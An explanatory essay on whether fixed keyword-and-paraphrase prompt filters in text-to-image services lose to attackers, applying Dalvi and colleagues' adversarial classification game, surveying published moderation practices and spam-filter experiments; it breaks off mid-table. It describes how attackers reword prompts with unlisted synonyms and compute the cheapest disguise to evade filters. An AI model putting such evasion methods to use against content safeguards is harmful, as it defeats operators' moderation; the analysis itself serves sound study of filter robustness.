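# Does a fixed keyword-and-paraphrase prompt filter lose to an attacker who anticipates it? Adversarial classification theory applied to text-to-image systems

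## What is a keyword-and-paraphrase filter, and what would it mean for it to lose?

A text-to-image system makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Midjourney, OpenAI, Stability AI, Adobe and other companies sell access to such systems, and all of them forbid certain pictures. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) compared the published rules of five providers. All five prohibited harassment, violence, explicit nudity and "shocking" content. Otherwise the rules differed a good deal. For instance, only OpenAI listed politics, health and spam.

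The simplest way to enforce such rules is a list of words. A program checks each prompt against the list and refuses any that match. The operator can also list obvious rewordings. But someone who badly wants a forbidden picture may anticipate the list when writing a prompt. This kind of contest predates image generators. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled classification as a game against an adversary who can alter inputs but loses utility by doing so. Whether the list loses depends on how it works and on what "lose" means.

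### From prompt to picture

Most of these systems have two main parts, which *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) describes as a text encoder and a diffusion model. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into vectors, rows of numbers that tend to be close together for texts with similar meanings. The diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the vectors, until a picture remains. (Some newer generators build the picture piece by piece instead, but they still process the text first.) Much of the difficulty with word lists arises because what appears in the picture depends on the vectors, so a prompt can produce an image of something without using any particular word for it.

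A check on the prompt comes before any of this. Searching a sentence for words takes almost no computing time, and a refused prompt never reaches the diffusion model, which saves the seconds of computing needed to generate an image.

The operator can also intervene inside the model. Liu and colleagues' Latent Guard measures how close the prompt's vectors lie to those of forbidden concepts and blocks the prompt if any of them is too close. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a different technique. When a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) detected a racy picture, the system ran the prompt again with a flag that steered the diffusion process away from such pictures.

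The last check is on the finished image. It wastes a full generation on every picture the operator rejects, but it tests the image itself, which is what the operator objects to. How safe a prompt looks can differ from how safe its image is. OpenAI found this when it built its image classifier. It first labelled training images by whether their prompts had looked unsafe, then found that unsafe-looking prompts could still produce safe images.

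Services combine these checks. Stability AI tells its customers that it analyses both prompts and generated images. Riccio and colleagues sent 161 prompts to each of five models, for 805 attempts in all. Most of the prompts were requests for pictures of people in situations that carry social stigma. The services censored about 24 percent of the attempts, most often by refusing the prompt and next most often by generating the images and then withholding them.

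### The list and its rewordings

A keyword filter blocks a prompt x exactly when x contains an expression from a list L, regardless of the rest of the prompt. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as matching against a predefined keyword dictionary and distinguishes it from classifiers, which work on learned features of the text. In the version that Liu and colleagues built for their tests, an expression counts as contained if it appears anywhere in the prompt, even inside a longer word. The filter is fixed if its rule does not change in response to how attackers behave.

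Imagine that a club of cat lovers runs a picture service and wants no dogs on it. Its filter blocks any prompt containing a word on a list, and the only word on the list is "dog". The filter stops "a dog on a beach" but lets "a hound on a beach" through. So the club adds "hound", "puppy" and "canine" from the paraphrase set of "dog", the expressions that can replace the word and keep roughly the same meaning. The result is still a keyword filter, with a longer list.

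The club can list only the rewordings that somebody there has thought of, so its list may leave out part of the paraphrase set. The phrase "roughly its meaning" also leaves the edge of that set vague. "Spaniel" is not a synonym of "dog", so "a spaniel asleep on the sofa" passes the filter even though the resulting picture would show a dog. A forbidden prompt that the filter lets through, like this one, is called a false negative.

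A false positive is the opposite error, an innocent prompt that the filter blocks. "A hot dog with mustard" is one. If the filter matches letters inside longer words, so is "a book of religious dogma". If "canine" is on the list, the filter also blocks a dentist's request for a drawing of a canine tooth. Adding an entry to the list can block prompts that used to pass but can't unblock any, so it may remove false negatives and add false positives, but never the reverse.

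Real services produce cases much like the club's. In *AI prompt words inappropriately marked as violations* (2024), a post on Adobe's community forum, a user reported that a prompt with "lasso" was refused but the same prompt with "lariat" went through. The user guessed that the three letters in the middle of "lasso" caused the refusal, but could not explain why "elk antlers with no background" was also refused.

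Attackers can use rewordings too, and researchers who test filters collect them much as an attacker would. Liu and colleagues had a language model replace the forbidden concept in each test prompt with a synonym, to find out which filters still caught it. The same set of expressions can therefore help an operator extend a filter or an attacker evade it, and research on paraphrases may be meant for either purpose.

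### Who uses word lists

Midjourney had the best-known list of blocked words. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) describes how the service refused a reporter's request for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse. The refusal message identified the blocked word and warned that users could lose access for circumventing the filter. The list also blocked many ordinary medical terms. A data analyst was unable to get a cheerful picture of a placenta as a present for a friend who studies the organ. The filter allowed "stethoscope" but blocked "speculum". Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that locking down prompts in this way gives "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

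Midjourney's list was not strictly fixed. According to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), the company's founder, David Holz, called the bans provisional, and moderators occasionally revised them after watching which words people used and what pictures resulted. The company added "arrest" after fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest spread, as reported in The Decoder's *Midjourney ends free image creation but finally comes to the web*. With version 5.1 of its model, Midjourney announced an "AI moderator" that would consider words in context instead of blocking single words, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*. It is hard to tell whether Midjourney still uses a word list as well. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes Midjourney as banning certain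 words in prompts, but Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* state only that the company blocks some text and image inputs automatically.

Leonardo.ai, another image service, provides slight first-hand evidence of word matching. Its manual for programmers, the *Guide to Handling Not Safe for Work Image Generation (NSFW)*, shows a one-word prompt that triggers an error message containing the same word, but the message might simply be echoing the input. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of existing safeguards, say only that Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appear to use lists, and they cite two web guides as evidence.

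OpenAI was more open about DALL·E 3, at least in October 2023. Its system card, a document that accompanies a model's release and describes its risks, lists five measures around the model: refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers on the prompt, blocklists, automatic rewriting of prompts, and classifiers on the image. The company based the blocklists on its experience with DALL·E 2, its own search for risks, and the behaviour of early users. It added more names of public figures after a trial in which up to 2.6 percent of the images contained such figures. OpenAI's testers also found that replacing sensitive words with harmless ones could still produce the unwanted picture, and the company took this as a reason to have several layers of checks. The card never presents the blocklist as a sufficient defence by itself.

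The most detailed public specification of a word list comes from the Chinese state. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard with the number GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Providers must use keywords, classification models and other means to check what users type. An appendix gives sizes for the keyword library:

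| Part of the library | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Whole library | 10,000 keywords |
| Each of 8 risks under "socialist core values", such as promoting violence or obscenity | 200 keywords |
| Each of 9 kinds of discrimination | 100 keywords |
| Updates | once a week |

The minimums for the separate risks add up to 2,500 keywords, so the provider can allocate the other three quarters of the smallest permissible library as it likes. The appendix is reference material, so its numbers are less binding than the main clauses. In a 2024 Chinese document translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the keyword library still had its own section in the main text. A library of this kind is revised weekly, so an attacker faces a fixed rule, but only for a week at a time.

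Companies otherwise disclose very little. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of how much AI developers reveal, gave Midjourney 14 points out of 100, tied with xAI for the lowest score. Neither company shares any information about how it reduces its models' risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Outsiders have to infer how a filter works from the prompts it refuses, but Riccio and colleagues found Midjourney hard to audit because repeated refusals could get them banned.

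*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists who use these tools, shows how much can be learned about a filter by working backward from its decisions. The study collected 2,092 prompts to DALL-E 3, 401 of which the system had rejected, and fitted a statistical model to find which single words were associated with rejection. "Body" and "fingers" were associated with rejection, and the name of the animation company Studio Ghibli with acceptance. These correlations do not show that a word is on a list, and the study warns against treating the result as a full audit of a black box. Moderation was also partly random. A word list alone would treat a repeated prompt the same way every time, so some other component must have contributed to the refusals.

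None of these documents shows a service expanding its list with paraphrases of the words already on it. In the recorded additions, OpenAI added names of public figures and Midjourney added a word from the news. The Chinese standard calls for breadth across risks and frequent updates, but doesn't mention rewordings. Companies publish so little that the lack of examples is weak evidence either way; a moderator who bans one word may well add its nearest synonyms without telling anybody. The keyword-and-paraphrase filter is perhaps most useful as a model of the best word list, the one a careful operator would build.

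### Three meanings of losing

Two people who disagree about whether such a filter loses may not be disagreeing about the filter at all.

In the weakest sense, the filter loses if it leaks, meaning that it lets through at least one forbidden prompt. The prompt must still be forbidden after rewording, since a club member who replaces "dog" with "cat" gets past the list but doesn't get a picture of a dog. Hardly any filter could be guaranteed never to leak, so leaking is not a weakness specific to word lists.

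A much stronger claim is that the filter collapses, meaning that every attacker who wants to get past it does. For that to be true, each attacker must find a rewording that passes and prefer the picture it yields to giving up. The claim also depends on who counts as an attacker, because someone who types the plain word, reads the refusal and leaves also wanted a forbidden picture but never tried to get around the filter.

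Finally, the filter may be outclassed, meaning the operator would do better with another filter or with none. This comparison includes false positives and the cost of running the filter, and leaks matter only for the harm they cause.

An invented example shows how far these senses of losing can diverge. In one week, 100 members of the cat club ask for a picture of a dog. Ninety type "dog", are refused and give up. The other ten reword the request and get one. The filter also refuses 30 innocent prompts, such as ones about hot dogs. The filter has leaked, and if only the ten who reworded count as attackers, it has also collapsed, even though it stopped 90 of the 100 members.

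Suppose each dog that gets through counts as 5 points of harm to the club and each innocent refusal counts as 1. The week's total is 10 × 5 + 30 × 1 = 80 points with the list and 100 × 5 = 500 with no filter, so a collapsed filter can still be much better than none. Suppose also that a classifier would stop the 90 dogs the list stops and six of the 10 it misses, and would refuse only 10 innocent prompts. The total would then be 4 × 5 + 10 × 1 = 30 points, and the classifier outclasses the list as long as the extra expense of running it is equivalent to less than 50 points.

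But the ten would adapt to the classifier too. If all of them found a way past it, the week's loss would be 10 × 5 + 10 × 1 = 60 points, and the classifier's advantage would shrink from 50 points to 20. A comparison that lets attackers adapt to the list but not to the classifier overstates what the club would gain by switching.

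## How does the game of Dalvi and colleagues work?

The first spam filters that learned from examples worked well until spammers began adding harmless words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Programmers updated the filters to detect those tricks, and spammers moved on to others. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues worked out a best move for each side of this game and tested both moves on real email.

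Earlier methods handled data that change over time, but they did not account for changes caused by the classifier itself, as when a filter blocks a word and people stop using it.

### The players and their payoffs

The game is between an operator, who runs a classifier, and an attacker, who wants to get malicious items past it. Each item, or instance, is a list of features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For an email, each feature might record whether a particular word occurs. Every instance is either malicious (+) or innocent (−), and each class has its own probability distribution over instances.

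Chance first produces an instance x. If x is malicious, the attacker may change it into a different instance, A(x). The attacker can't alter innocent instances, so for them A(x) = x. The classifier C receives only A(x) and returns a verdict, + or −. Four sets of numbers then determine how well each player has done:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U_C(verdict, truth) | Operator's utility from a verdict, given the true class |
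| V_i | Operator's cost of measuring feature i |
| U_A(verdict, truth) | Attacker's utility from a verdict, given the true class |
| W_i(x_i, x_i′) | Attacker's cost of changing feature i from x_i to x_i′ |

The first sign in the brackets is the classifier's verdict and the second is the true class. U_C(+, −) is therefore the operator's utility from a false positive, and U_C(−, +) is the operator's utility from a false negative. Both are normally negative, while correct verdicts have positive utility. The attacker gains utility when a malicious instance passes, loses utility when the classifier catches one, and gets none from innocent instances, whatever the verdict. The modification cost of a whole instance, W(x, x′), is the sum of the costs of changing its features.

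Each player tries to maximise an expected utility. The operator's is

Σ P(x, y) × [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ V_i]

and the attacker's is

Σ P(x, y) × [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

In both formulas the outer sum runs over every instance x and class y, weighted by how often that combination occurs. The inner sum in the operator's formula covers the features the classifier measures. Measurement costs matter in fields such as counter-terrorism, where gathering information takes staff and equipment. Looking up a word in an email takes almost no resources, so the spam experiments do not test this part of the model.

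The players' interests conflict, but they are not exact opposites. A false positive hurts the operator without helping the attacker, and the modification cost lowers the attacker's utility without raising the operator's. Because of that cost, evading the classifier isn't always worthwhile. Dalvi and colleagues remark that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it stops helping to sell the product.

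### Naive Bayes

The game allows any classifier, but Dalvi and colleagues solve it for naive Bayes, which was then the standard choice for spam. The idea is to compare how common an instance is among malicious items with how common it is among innocent ones. Since few emails repeat word for word, nobody can count how often a whole email occurs in each class. Naive Bayes avoids the problem by treating the features as independent within each class and multiplying their separate probabilities:

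P(x | y) = P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | y) × … × P(xₙ | y)

The independence assumption is false for real text, where "credit" and "card" tend to appear together, but the classifier is often right anyway. Training it requires only counting.

It is convenient to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-odds score of an instance is

LO(x) = ln [P(+) / P(−)] + Σ ln [P(x_i | +) / P(x_i | −)]

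Each feature contributes its own term to the score. Suppose that on a linguistics mailing list the word "free" occurs in 20 percent of spam and 1 percent of legitimate messages. Its presence adds ln 20, or about 3. If "syntax" occurs in 1 percent of spam and 20 percent of legitimate messages, its presence subtracts about 3. A spammer who can't do without "free" can therefore offset it by including "syntax".

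How high a score should count as spam depends on the utilities. Flagging an instance is the better choice when

P(+ | x) / P(− | x) > [U_C(−, −) − U_C(+, −)] / [U_C(+, +) − U_C(−, +)]

In the spam tests, a correct verdict scored 1, a missed spam message scored −1, and a blocked legitimate message scored −10, −100 or −1,000, depending on the test. With a penalty of 10, the right-hand side is (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, so the classifier flags a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not, which means a probability above about 85 percent. With a penalty of 1,000, the required probability rises to 99.8 percent.

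A keyword filter blocks a message because of a single expression, while naive Bayes weighs all the words it measures. This difference matters even when spammers aren't reacting to the filter. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* compared naive Bayes with the keyword patterns in Microsoft's Outlook under that condition. Naive Bayes caught 82 percent of the spam, and the keyword patterns caught 53 percent. About 1 percent of the messages that naive Bayes flagged were legitimate, compared with 12 percent of those the patterns flagged.

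### The attacker's move

The attacker knows the classifier and moves first against it. If a malicious instance already scores below the threshold, there is nothing to do. Otherwise the attacker has to bring the score down by at least

gap(x) = LO(x) − threshold

where the threshold is the logarithm of the right-hand side above. Changing feature i from x_i to x_i′ lowers the score by some amount, ΔLO(i, x_i′), and costs W_i(x_i, x_i′). The attacker wants the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap. Dalvi and colleagues write this as an integer program, a problem of optimising a sum over variables that can take only whole-number values. Let δ(i, x_i′) be 1 if the attacker makes that change and 0 if not. The task is then to

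minimise Σ W_i(x_i, x_i′) δ(i, x_i′)

subject to Σ ΔLO(i, x_i′) δ(i, x_i′) ≥ gap(x)

with at most one new value for each feature. The altered instance that solves this problem is the minimum cost camouflage of x, or MCC(x).

Consider an invented email that advertises watches. To keep the arithmetic simple, measure scores in whole points, and suppose that the gap is 10 points. The spammer can replace any of three words with a milder synonym:

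| Word replaced | Points off the score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "free" | 7 | 4 |
| "cheap" | 5 | 3 |
| "sale" | 5 | 3 |

Replacing "free" gains the spammer the most points per unit of cost, at 1.75. But a spammer who starts there still has 3 points to go and must replace a second word, which brings the total cost to 7. Replacing "cheap" and "sale" instead closes the gap exactly, at a cost of 6.

Picking the best bargain first can fail here for the same reason it fails in the knapsack problem, where a hiker chooses which objects to pack to get the most value within a weight limit. Because the knapsack problem is a special case of the attacker's problem, the attacker's problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly and exactly.

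In practice this barely protects the operator. If the attacker rounds all scores to whole points, as in the example, dynamic programming finds the answer fast. This technique solves small versions of a problem, stores the answers, and builds larger ones from them. If only "free" can change, closing a gap of 5 points costs 4, and closing 10 is impossible. If "cheap" can change too, closing 5 points costs 3, and closing 10 costs 7. When "sale" can also change, the spammer has two ways to close 10 points. He can leave "sale" alone at a cost of 7, or replace it at a cost of 3 and close the remaining 5 points at the lowest cost already found, which is also 3. The second option is better because it costs 6 in total.

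The running time is proportional to the gap in points and the total number of values the features can take. Finer rounding makes the answer as precise as the attacker likes but takes longer. When the attacker can only add words and every addition costs the same, the attacker can skip this calculation and add the most innocent-looking words first.

Having found the cheapest disguise, the attacker decides whether to use it. The evasion gain is ΔU_A = U_A(−, +) − U_A(+, +), the difference between getting through and getting caught. The rule is

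A(x) = MCC(x) if the classifier flags x and W(x, MCC(x)) < ΔU_A; otherwise A(x) = x

A spammer with an evasion gain of 20 would disguise the watch advertisement, since the disguise costs only 6 units. A spammer with an evasion gain of 5 would leave it unchanged, and the classifier would block it. The second spammer can decide this without searching for a disguise, because even at the best available rate of 1.75 points per unit, closing a gap of 10 points costs at least 5.7 units, which is more than the gain. Dalvi and colleagues use this shortcut to exclude messages with very high scores from the search.

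Researchers still use the cost of the lowest-cost disguise to measure how well a classifier resists attack. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) calls this the minimum evasion cost. For every type of classifier it tests, attackers can disguise a large share of the phishing attempts with one change of the lowest-cost kind.

### The operator's reply

The operator can work out everything that the attacker can. For any malicious instance x, the operator can compute the disguise that a rational attacker would choose, and so can estimate how often each disguised version will arrive. This changes only one of the quantities in naive Bayes. The overall share of malicious instances stays the same, and so does the distribution of innocent ones, because the attacker can't touch them. What the operator must recompute is the probability of seeing x′ given that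 it is malicious:

P_A(x′ | +) = Σ P(x | +), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

The rest of the decision proceeds as before, with the new probability in place of the old one.

Suppose that in a large batch of mail a certain text x′ would normally occur in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message. Plain naive Bayes lets it through. But suppose x′ is also the easiest disguise for 300 other spam messages. After the spammers disguise them, 301 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones share this text. The odds that such a message is spam are now about 15 to 1, well above the threshold of 5.5, so the adversary-aware classifier blocks every message with the text x′, including the 20 legitimate ones.

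At the other end of the scale, the formula makes the aware classifier let through any instance that plain naive Bayes flags but an attacker could easily disguise. By assumption, every attacker who has such an instance disguises it, and nobody would choose a flagged text as a disguise, so the probability that it is malicious is zero. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, found a milder version of this effect in their own classifier and used it to explain why that classifier blocked less legitimate mail than naive Bayes did.

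The effect helps only if attackers behave as the model predicts. If the cat club reasoned this way and believed that everyone who wanted a dog would reword the request, it would allow the word "dog". The 90 members who just type "dog" would then get their pictures.

The sum is hard to compute because a huge number of original instances could have been disguised as any given x′. Two facts about cheapest disguises narrow the search. The first is that a cheapest disguise contains no unnecessary changes. Undoing any one change must bring the score back over the threshold, or the attacker would have saved money by leaving it out. So for each x′, the operator needs to consider only the changes whose reversal would get it flagged again.

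The second fact concerns instances partway between an original and its disguise. If x′ is the cheapest disguise for an email with three words to replace, it is also the cheapest for the same email with one of the three already replaced. It follows that whenever x′ disguises anything, it disguises some instance only one change away. Adding up the probabilities of these near neighbours gives a lower bound on the sum, and allowing every combination of the candidate changes gives an upper bound. In the spam tests the lower bound was good enough to classify by. (The printed algorithm for the aware classifier seems to contain a slip. Its line for the utility of flagging a message uses U_C(−, +) where the paper's own decision rule requires U_C(+, −).)

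### What the solution assumes

Dalvi and colleagues state five assumptions:

1. Both players know all the relevant parameters: the measurement costs, the modification costs, both sets of utilities, and the trained naive Bayes model, including which features it measures.
2. The attacker believes that the operator is unaware of any attacker and is using plain naive Bayes.
3. The operator assumes that the attacker uses the optimal strategy against plain naive Bayes.
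4. Nobody has tampered with the training examples.
5. Modification costs are never negative and are zero only when nothing changes. Changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it by way of some intermediate value.

In the main analysis, each player also moves only once. The attacker chooses the strategy that does best against plain naive Bayes, and the operator then chooses the strategy that does best against that attack.

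Later researchers have mostly objected to the first assumption. Dalvi and colleagues themselves thought it unlikely to hold in practice, though they expected that each side could roughly guess the other's parameters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic and studied attackers who must learn about a classifier by sending it queries. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the criticism for security in general, where each side has good reason to hide what it knows.

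Naveiro and colleagues tested how much the assumption matters. Their operator has only probability distributions for the attacker's utilities, costs and beliefs, and averages over the attacks that might result. When the simulated attacker behaved almost exactly as expected, this averaging method did about as well as a solution that took the attacker's parameters as known. When the attacker's beliefs differed more from the expected ones, the known-parameter solution got worse, while the averaging method still performed well. However, an operator who overestimated the uncertainty lost accuracy against a predictable attacker.

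The second assumption is more damaging to any claim that the aware classifier wins. Under it, the attacker knows everything about plain naive Bayes but is wrong about which classifier is running. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, point out that the attacker in this model bases the attack on the original classifier and never on its replacement. They say that adapting the classifier in this way leads to a never-ending game, and look instead for an equilibrium of a game with sequential moves. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, similarly describe the 2004 analysis as the first two steps of a longer exchange of best responses.

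The aware classifier lets through undisguised spam if its operator expects spammers to disguise it. In a third step, a spammer who found this out could stop disguising those messages.

### Why not solve for an equilibrium?

The usual way to avoid stopping at an arbitrary step is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Dalvi and colleagues state one theorem about this, for a binary cost model in which the attacker can turn x into x′ either at a cost of one unit or not at all. Under such costs, every game has an equilibrium of this kind, and the time needed to compute one grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of instances. The paper omits the proof for lack of space.

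The theorem's claim about time is more informative than its claim that an equilibrium exists, because John Nash had already shown in 1950 that any game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. Even the claim about time is weaker than it sounds, because the number of instances grows exponentially with the number of features. Fifty yes-or-no features allow more than 10¹⁵ different instances.

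For general costs, Dalvi and colleagues left open whether equilibria exist and what form they take. The first of their several reasons was the number of strategies. With only 10 yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible instances. A classifier assigns one of two verdicts to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible classifiers, a number with 309 digits. The best general methods then known for finding an equilibrium could take time exponential in that number. Finding a correlated equilibrium, a looser type of solution, would take less work but still be far from feasible.

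Players would also need the exact probability of every instance, which nobody has. An equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays perfectly, so standard game theory gives no guidance on how to play against real spammers, who make mistakes.

The alternating scheme was meant to better reflect practice, where someone deploys a filter, attackers respond, and the operator responds to them. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call it "forward myopic" because each player looks only at the opponent's latest move. They also describe later work that gives conditions under which some prediction games have exactly one equilibrium.

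### The tests on spam

Dalvi and colleagues tried the two strategies on two collections of email. The first, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* introduced it as a public benchmark, since researchers can't publish people's private mail. The second collection had 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones about conferences and jobs.

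Simulated spammers attacked in three ways. In the first two, they could only add words, at one unit per word in the first and 0.1 units per character in the second. In the third, they replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, at one unit per replacement. An evasion gain of 20 limited them to 20 added or replaced words, or 200 added characters. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam got through, for the lowest and highest penalties on false positives.

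| Attack | Plain, penalty 10 | Aware, penalty 10 | Plain, penalty 1,000 | Aware, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – | 165 | – |
| Added words, cost per word | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| Added words, cost per character | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

Adding words got all 481 spam messages past plain naive Bayes when each added word counted against the spammer, and all but four when each added character did. Replacing words with synonyms was less reliable. Of the 387 spam messages that naive Bayes caught unaltered, it still caught 73 after the spammers made their best substitutions. Spammers can add any word in the vocabulary, but they can replace a word only with its synonyms in WordNet, and most words have few.

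The aware classifier undid almost all the damage from added words. When the attacker used synonyms, it missed 164 messages, compared with 408 for plain naive Bayes. Naive Bayes missed 94 in untouched mail.

False positives were rare throughout. With a penalty of 10, plain naive Bayes blocked two legitimate messages. The aware classifier blocked one when the spammers used synonyms and none when they added words. Dalvi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the effect described earlier, in which a message that looks like unaltered spam is more likely to be legitimate because spammers seldom send a message unaltered.

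The counts also show whether a filter was better than no filter. With a penalty of 10, a mail system with no filter would gain 2,412 points for the legitimate messages and lose 481 for the spam, for a total of 1,931. Plain naive Bayes scored 2,683 on untouched mail. Once spammers added words at one unit each, it scored 1,909, because it stopped no spam and still blocked two legitimate messages. In the terms of the earlier comparison, it had leaked, collapsed and been outclassed, scoring 22 points less than no filter. The aware classifier scored 2,707 against the same attack.

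The synonym attack did less harm. Plain naive Bayes scored 2,055 against it, still better than no filter, and the aware classifier scored 2,554. On the second collection, where more than half the mail was spam, the attacks pushed the utility of plain naive Bayes below zero.

The tests behind these results favored the aware classifier, because the simulated spammers used the exact strategy it was designed to counter, with the same costs and the same false belief that they were facing plain naive Bayes. The tests measure what an operator gains by predicting an attack correctly, and don't include a spammer who knows that the classifier has changed.

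The weakness of the plain classifier is better established, because other researchers have found it in other tests. When Naveiro and colleagues let spammers add at most two words per message, naive Bayes missed every spam message in their Ling-Spam test, while a faster approximation of their own method missed about 6 percent.

More elaborate classifiers do not avoid the problem. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* compares four standard classifiers on 4,601 emails before and after an attack. Naive Bayes fell from 89 to 77 percent accuracy and a neural network from 91 to 76 percent. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell from 95 percent, the highest of the four, to 66 percent, the lowest.

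### What happens when play continues

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds on Ling-Spam, with spammers who could only add words. After each round, the attacker trained a naive Bayes model to imitate the classifier then in use and found the smallest changes that would disguise spam from the imitation. Using naive Bayes was a simplification, since the real classifier no longer had that form, but the imitations performed about as well as the originals. The operator then responded with a new aware classifier.

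The aware classifier did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium. The operator's average utility kept alternating between two values.

The cause was a cycle in the words that spammers added. Suppose "syntax" starts out as one of the words that most strongly suggest a message is legitimate, so spammers put it in all their messages. In that round's mail, "syntax" appears in a great deal of spam, so a model trained on it no longer counts the word as a sign of legitimacy. Spammers use other words in the next round, and "syntax" disappears from spam. The next model trained counts it as a sign of legitimacy again, and the spammers go back to it.

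Such a cycle doesn't prove that the game has no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always choose the move that beats the opponent's last one will cycle forever, although the game has an equilibrium in which both choose at random. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017) found similar equilibria in a related game, where the attacker keeps the reward from an attack even when the classifier detects it but pays a penalty for detection. In equilibrium, the operator has to choose at random among several classifiers, each of which flags attacks whose reward to the attacker exceeds a threshold. The paper also gives an efficient method for computing all of the game's Nash equilibria.

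## Does the theory say that a fixed list is beaten by construction?

In the 2004 spam tests, spammers who were penalized for each added word got every message past plain naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues solved their game only for naive Bayes. A word list is a cruder rule, but it combines words differently, so their result doesn't show that a list would lose at least as badly. To see what their theory implies for a list, one has to put the list into the model and work out the attacker's best response again.

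### The list as a disjunction

A keyword filter blocks a prompt if it contains at least one expression on its list. Logicians call this kind of rule, a series of conditions joined by "or", a disjunction. Lowd and Meek treat disjunctions separately from linear classifiers such as naive Bayes, which add up weights.

One can still write the list as a score, which makes the two rules easy to compare. Give every listed expression one point and every other word none, and block any prompt that scores above zero. Naive Bayes also gives negative points, which is how "syntax" could offset "free" in an email. A list has no negative points. If the cat club's filter blocks "a dog on a beach", it also blocks "a dog on a beach with two cats, a parasol and a bowl of cream". However many innocent words the attacker adds, the prompt stays blocked as long as "dog" is in it. The attack that did the most damage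 to naive Bayes therefore does nothing to a list. (The operator pays for this immunity in false positives, since no amount of mustard will get a hot dog through.)

The attacker has to take out every listed expression and put something unlisted in its place. Write L for the list and S(a) for the paraphrase set of an expression a. If the prompt x contains the listed expressions a₁ to a_k, its minimum cost camouflage costs

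W(x, MCC(x)) = Σ min W(a_j, s)

where the sum runs over the k listed expressions and each minimum runs over the members s of S(a_j) that are not in L. If L covers the whole of any S(a_j), the prompt has no disguise.

In the earlier example of the spammer with the watches, the lowest-cost disguise against naive Bayes cost 6. If "free", "cheap" and "sale" are all on a list, he has to replace all three, which costs 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. If only "free" is on the list, the cost is 4. A list can therefore be harder or easier to get past than naive Bayes, depending on how many of the attacker's words it contains. But the attacker's calculation becomes trivial, because he has to replace every listed word. Instead of solving a knapsack problem to choose which words to change, he looks up the lowest-cost unlisted substitute for each one.

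The 2004 model defines W as the sum of the costs of the individual changes, but for pictures this sum is only an approximation. A new description of the whole scene may replace two listed expressions and cost less than two separate changes. But two vague substitutes in one prompt may cost more than the sum of their separate costs, because the generator may be more likely to misinterpret them together.

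If the features record only which words are present, replacing "dog" with "hound" is two changes, a removal and an addition, and a formula that counts both will overstate the attacker's effort in using a synonym. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik proposed a formula that allows for swaps within a class of equivalent words. In their test on Enron company email, where the classes grouped similar spellings, it gave significantly lower estimates of effort than the old formula, and the difference grew with the size of the classes.

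They also tried merging each class into a single feature, which is present if any member of the class is. This is again a disjunction, and for one sensitive word it is the same as the club's list of "dog", "hound", "puppy" and "canine". Classifiers built on merged features often beat two specialised game-theoretic methods on the Enron mail but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. These classifiers still weighed the merged features against one another, so their results are only loosely relevant to a filter that blocks on a single match.

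### The condition for losing

Since a rational attacker uses a disguise only if it costs less than the evasion gain, a forbidden prompt gets through exactly when its cheapest unlisted version costs less than ΔU_A. (A prompt with no listed expression in it counts as an unlisted version of itself, at a cost of zero.)

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) derives the same condition for a setting where nobody has to be malicious. In its example, a school considers how many books an applicant's parents own, because the number predicts success. Parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody will read. In the model, rejection is worth −1 to an applicant and acceptance is worth 1, so applicants change their features only if the change costs less than the gain of 2.

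Suppose there are exactly six ways, e0 to e5, to express some forbidden idea. The attacker most wants to write e0. The others have modification costs of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12, because they produce worse pictures or take more work to write. The evasion gain is 5.

| On the list | Cheapest unlisted expression | Cost | Gain minus cost | Attacker's best response |
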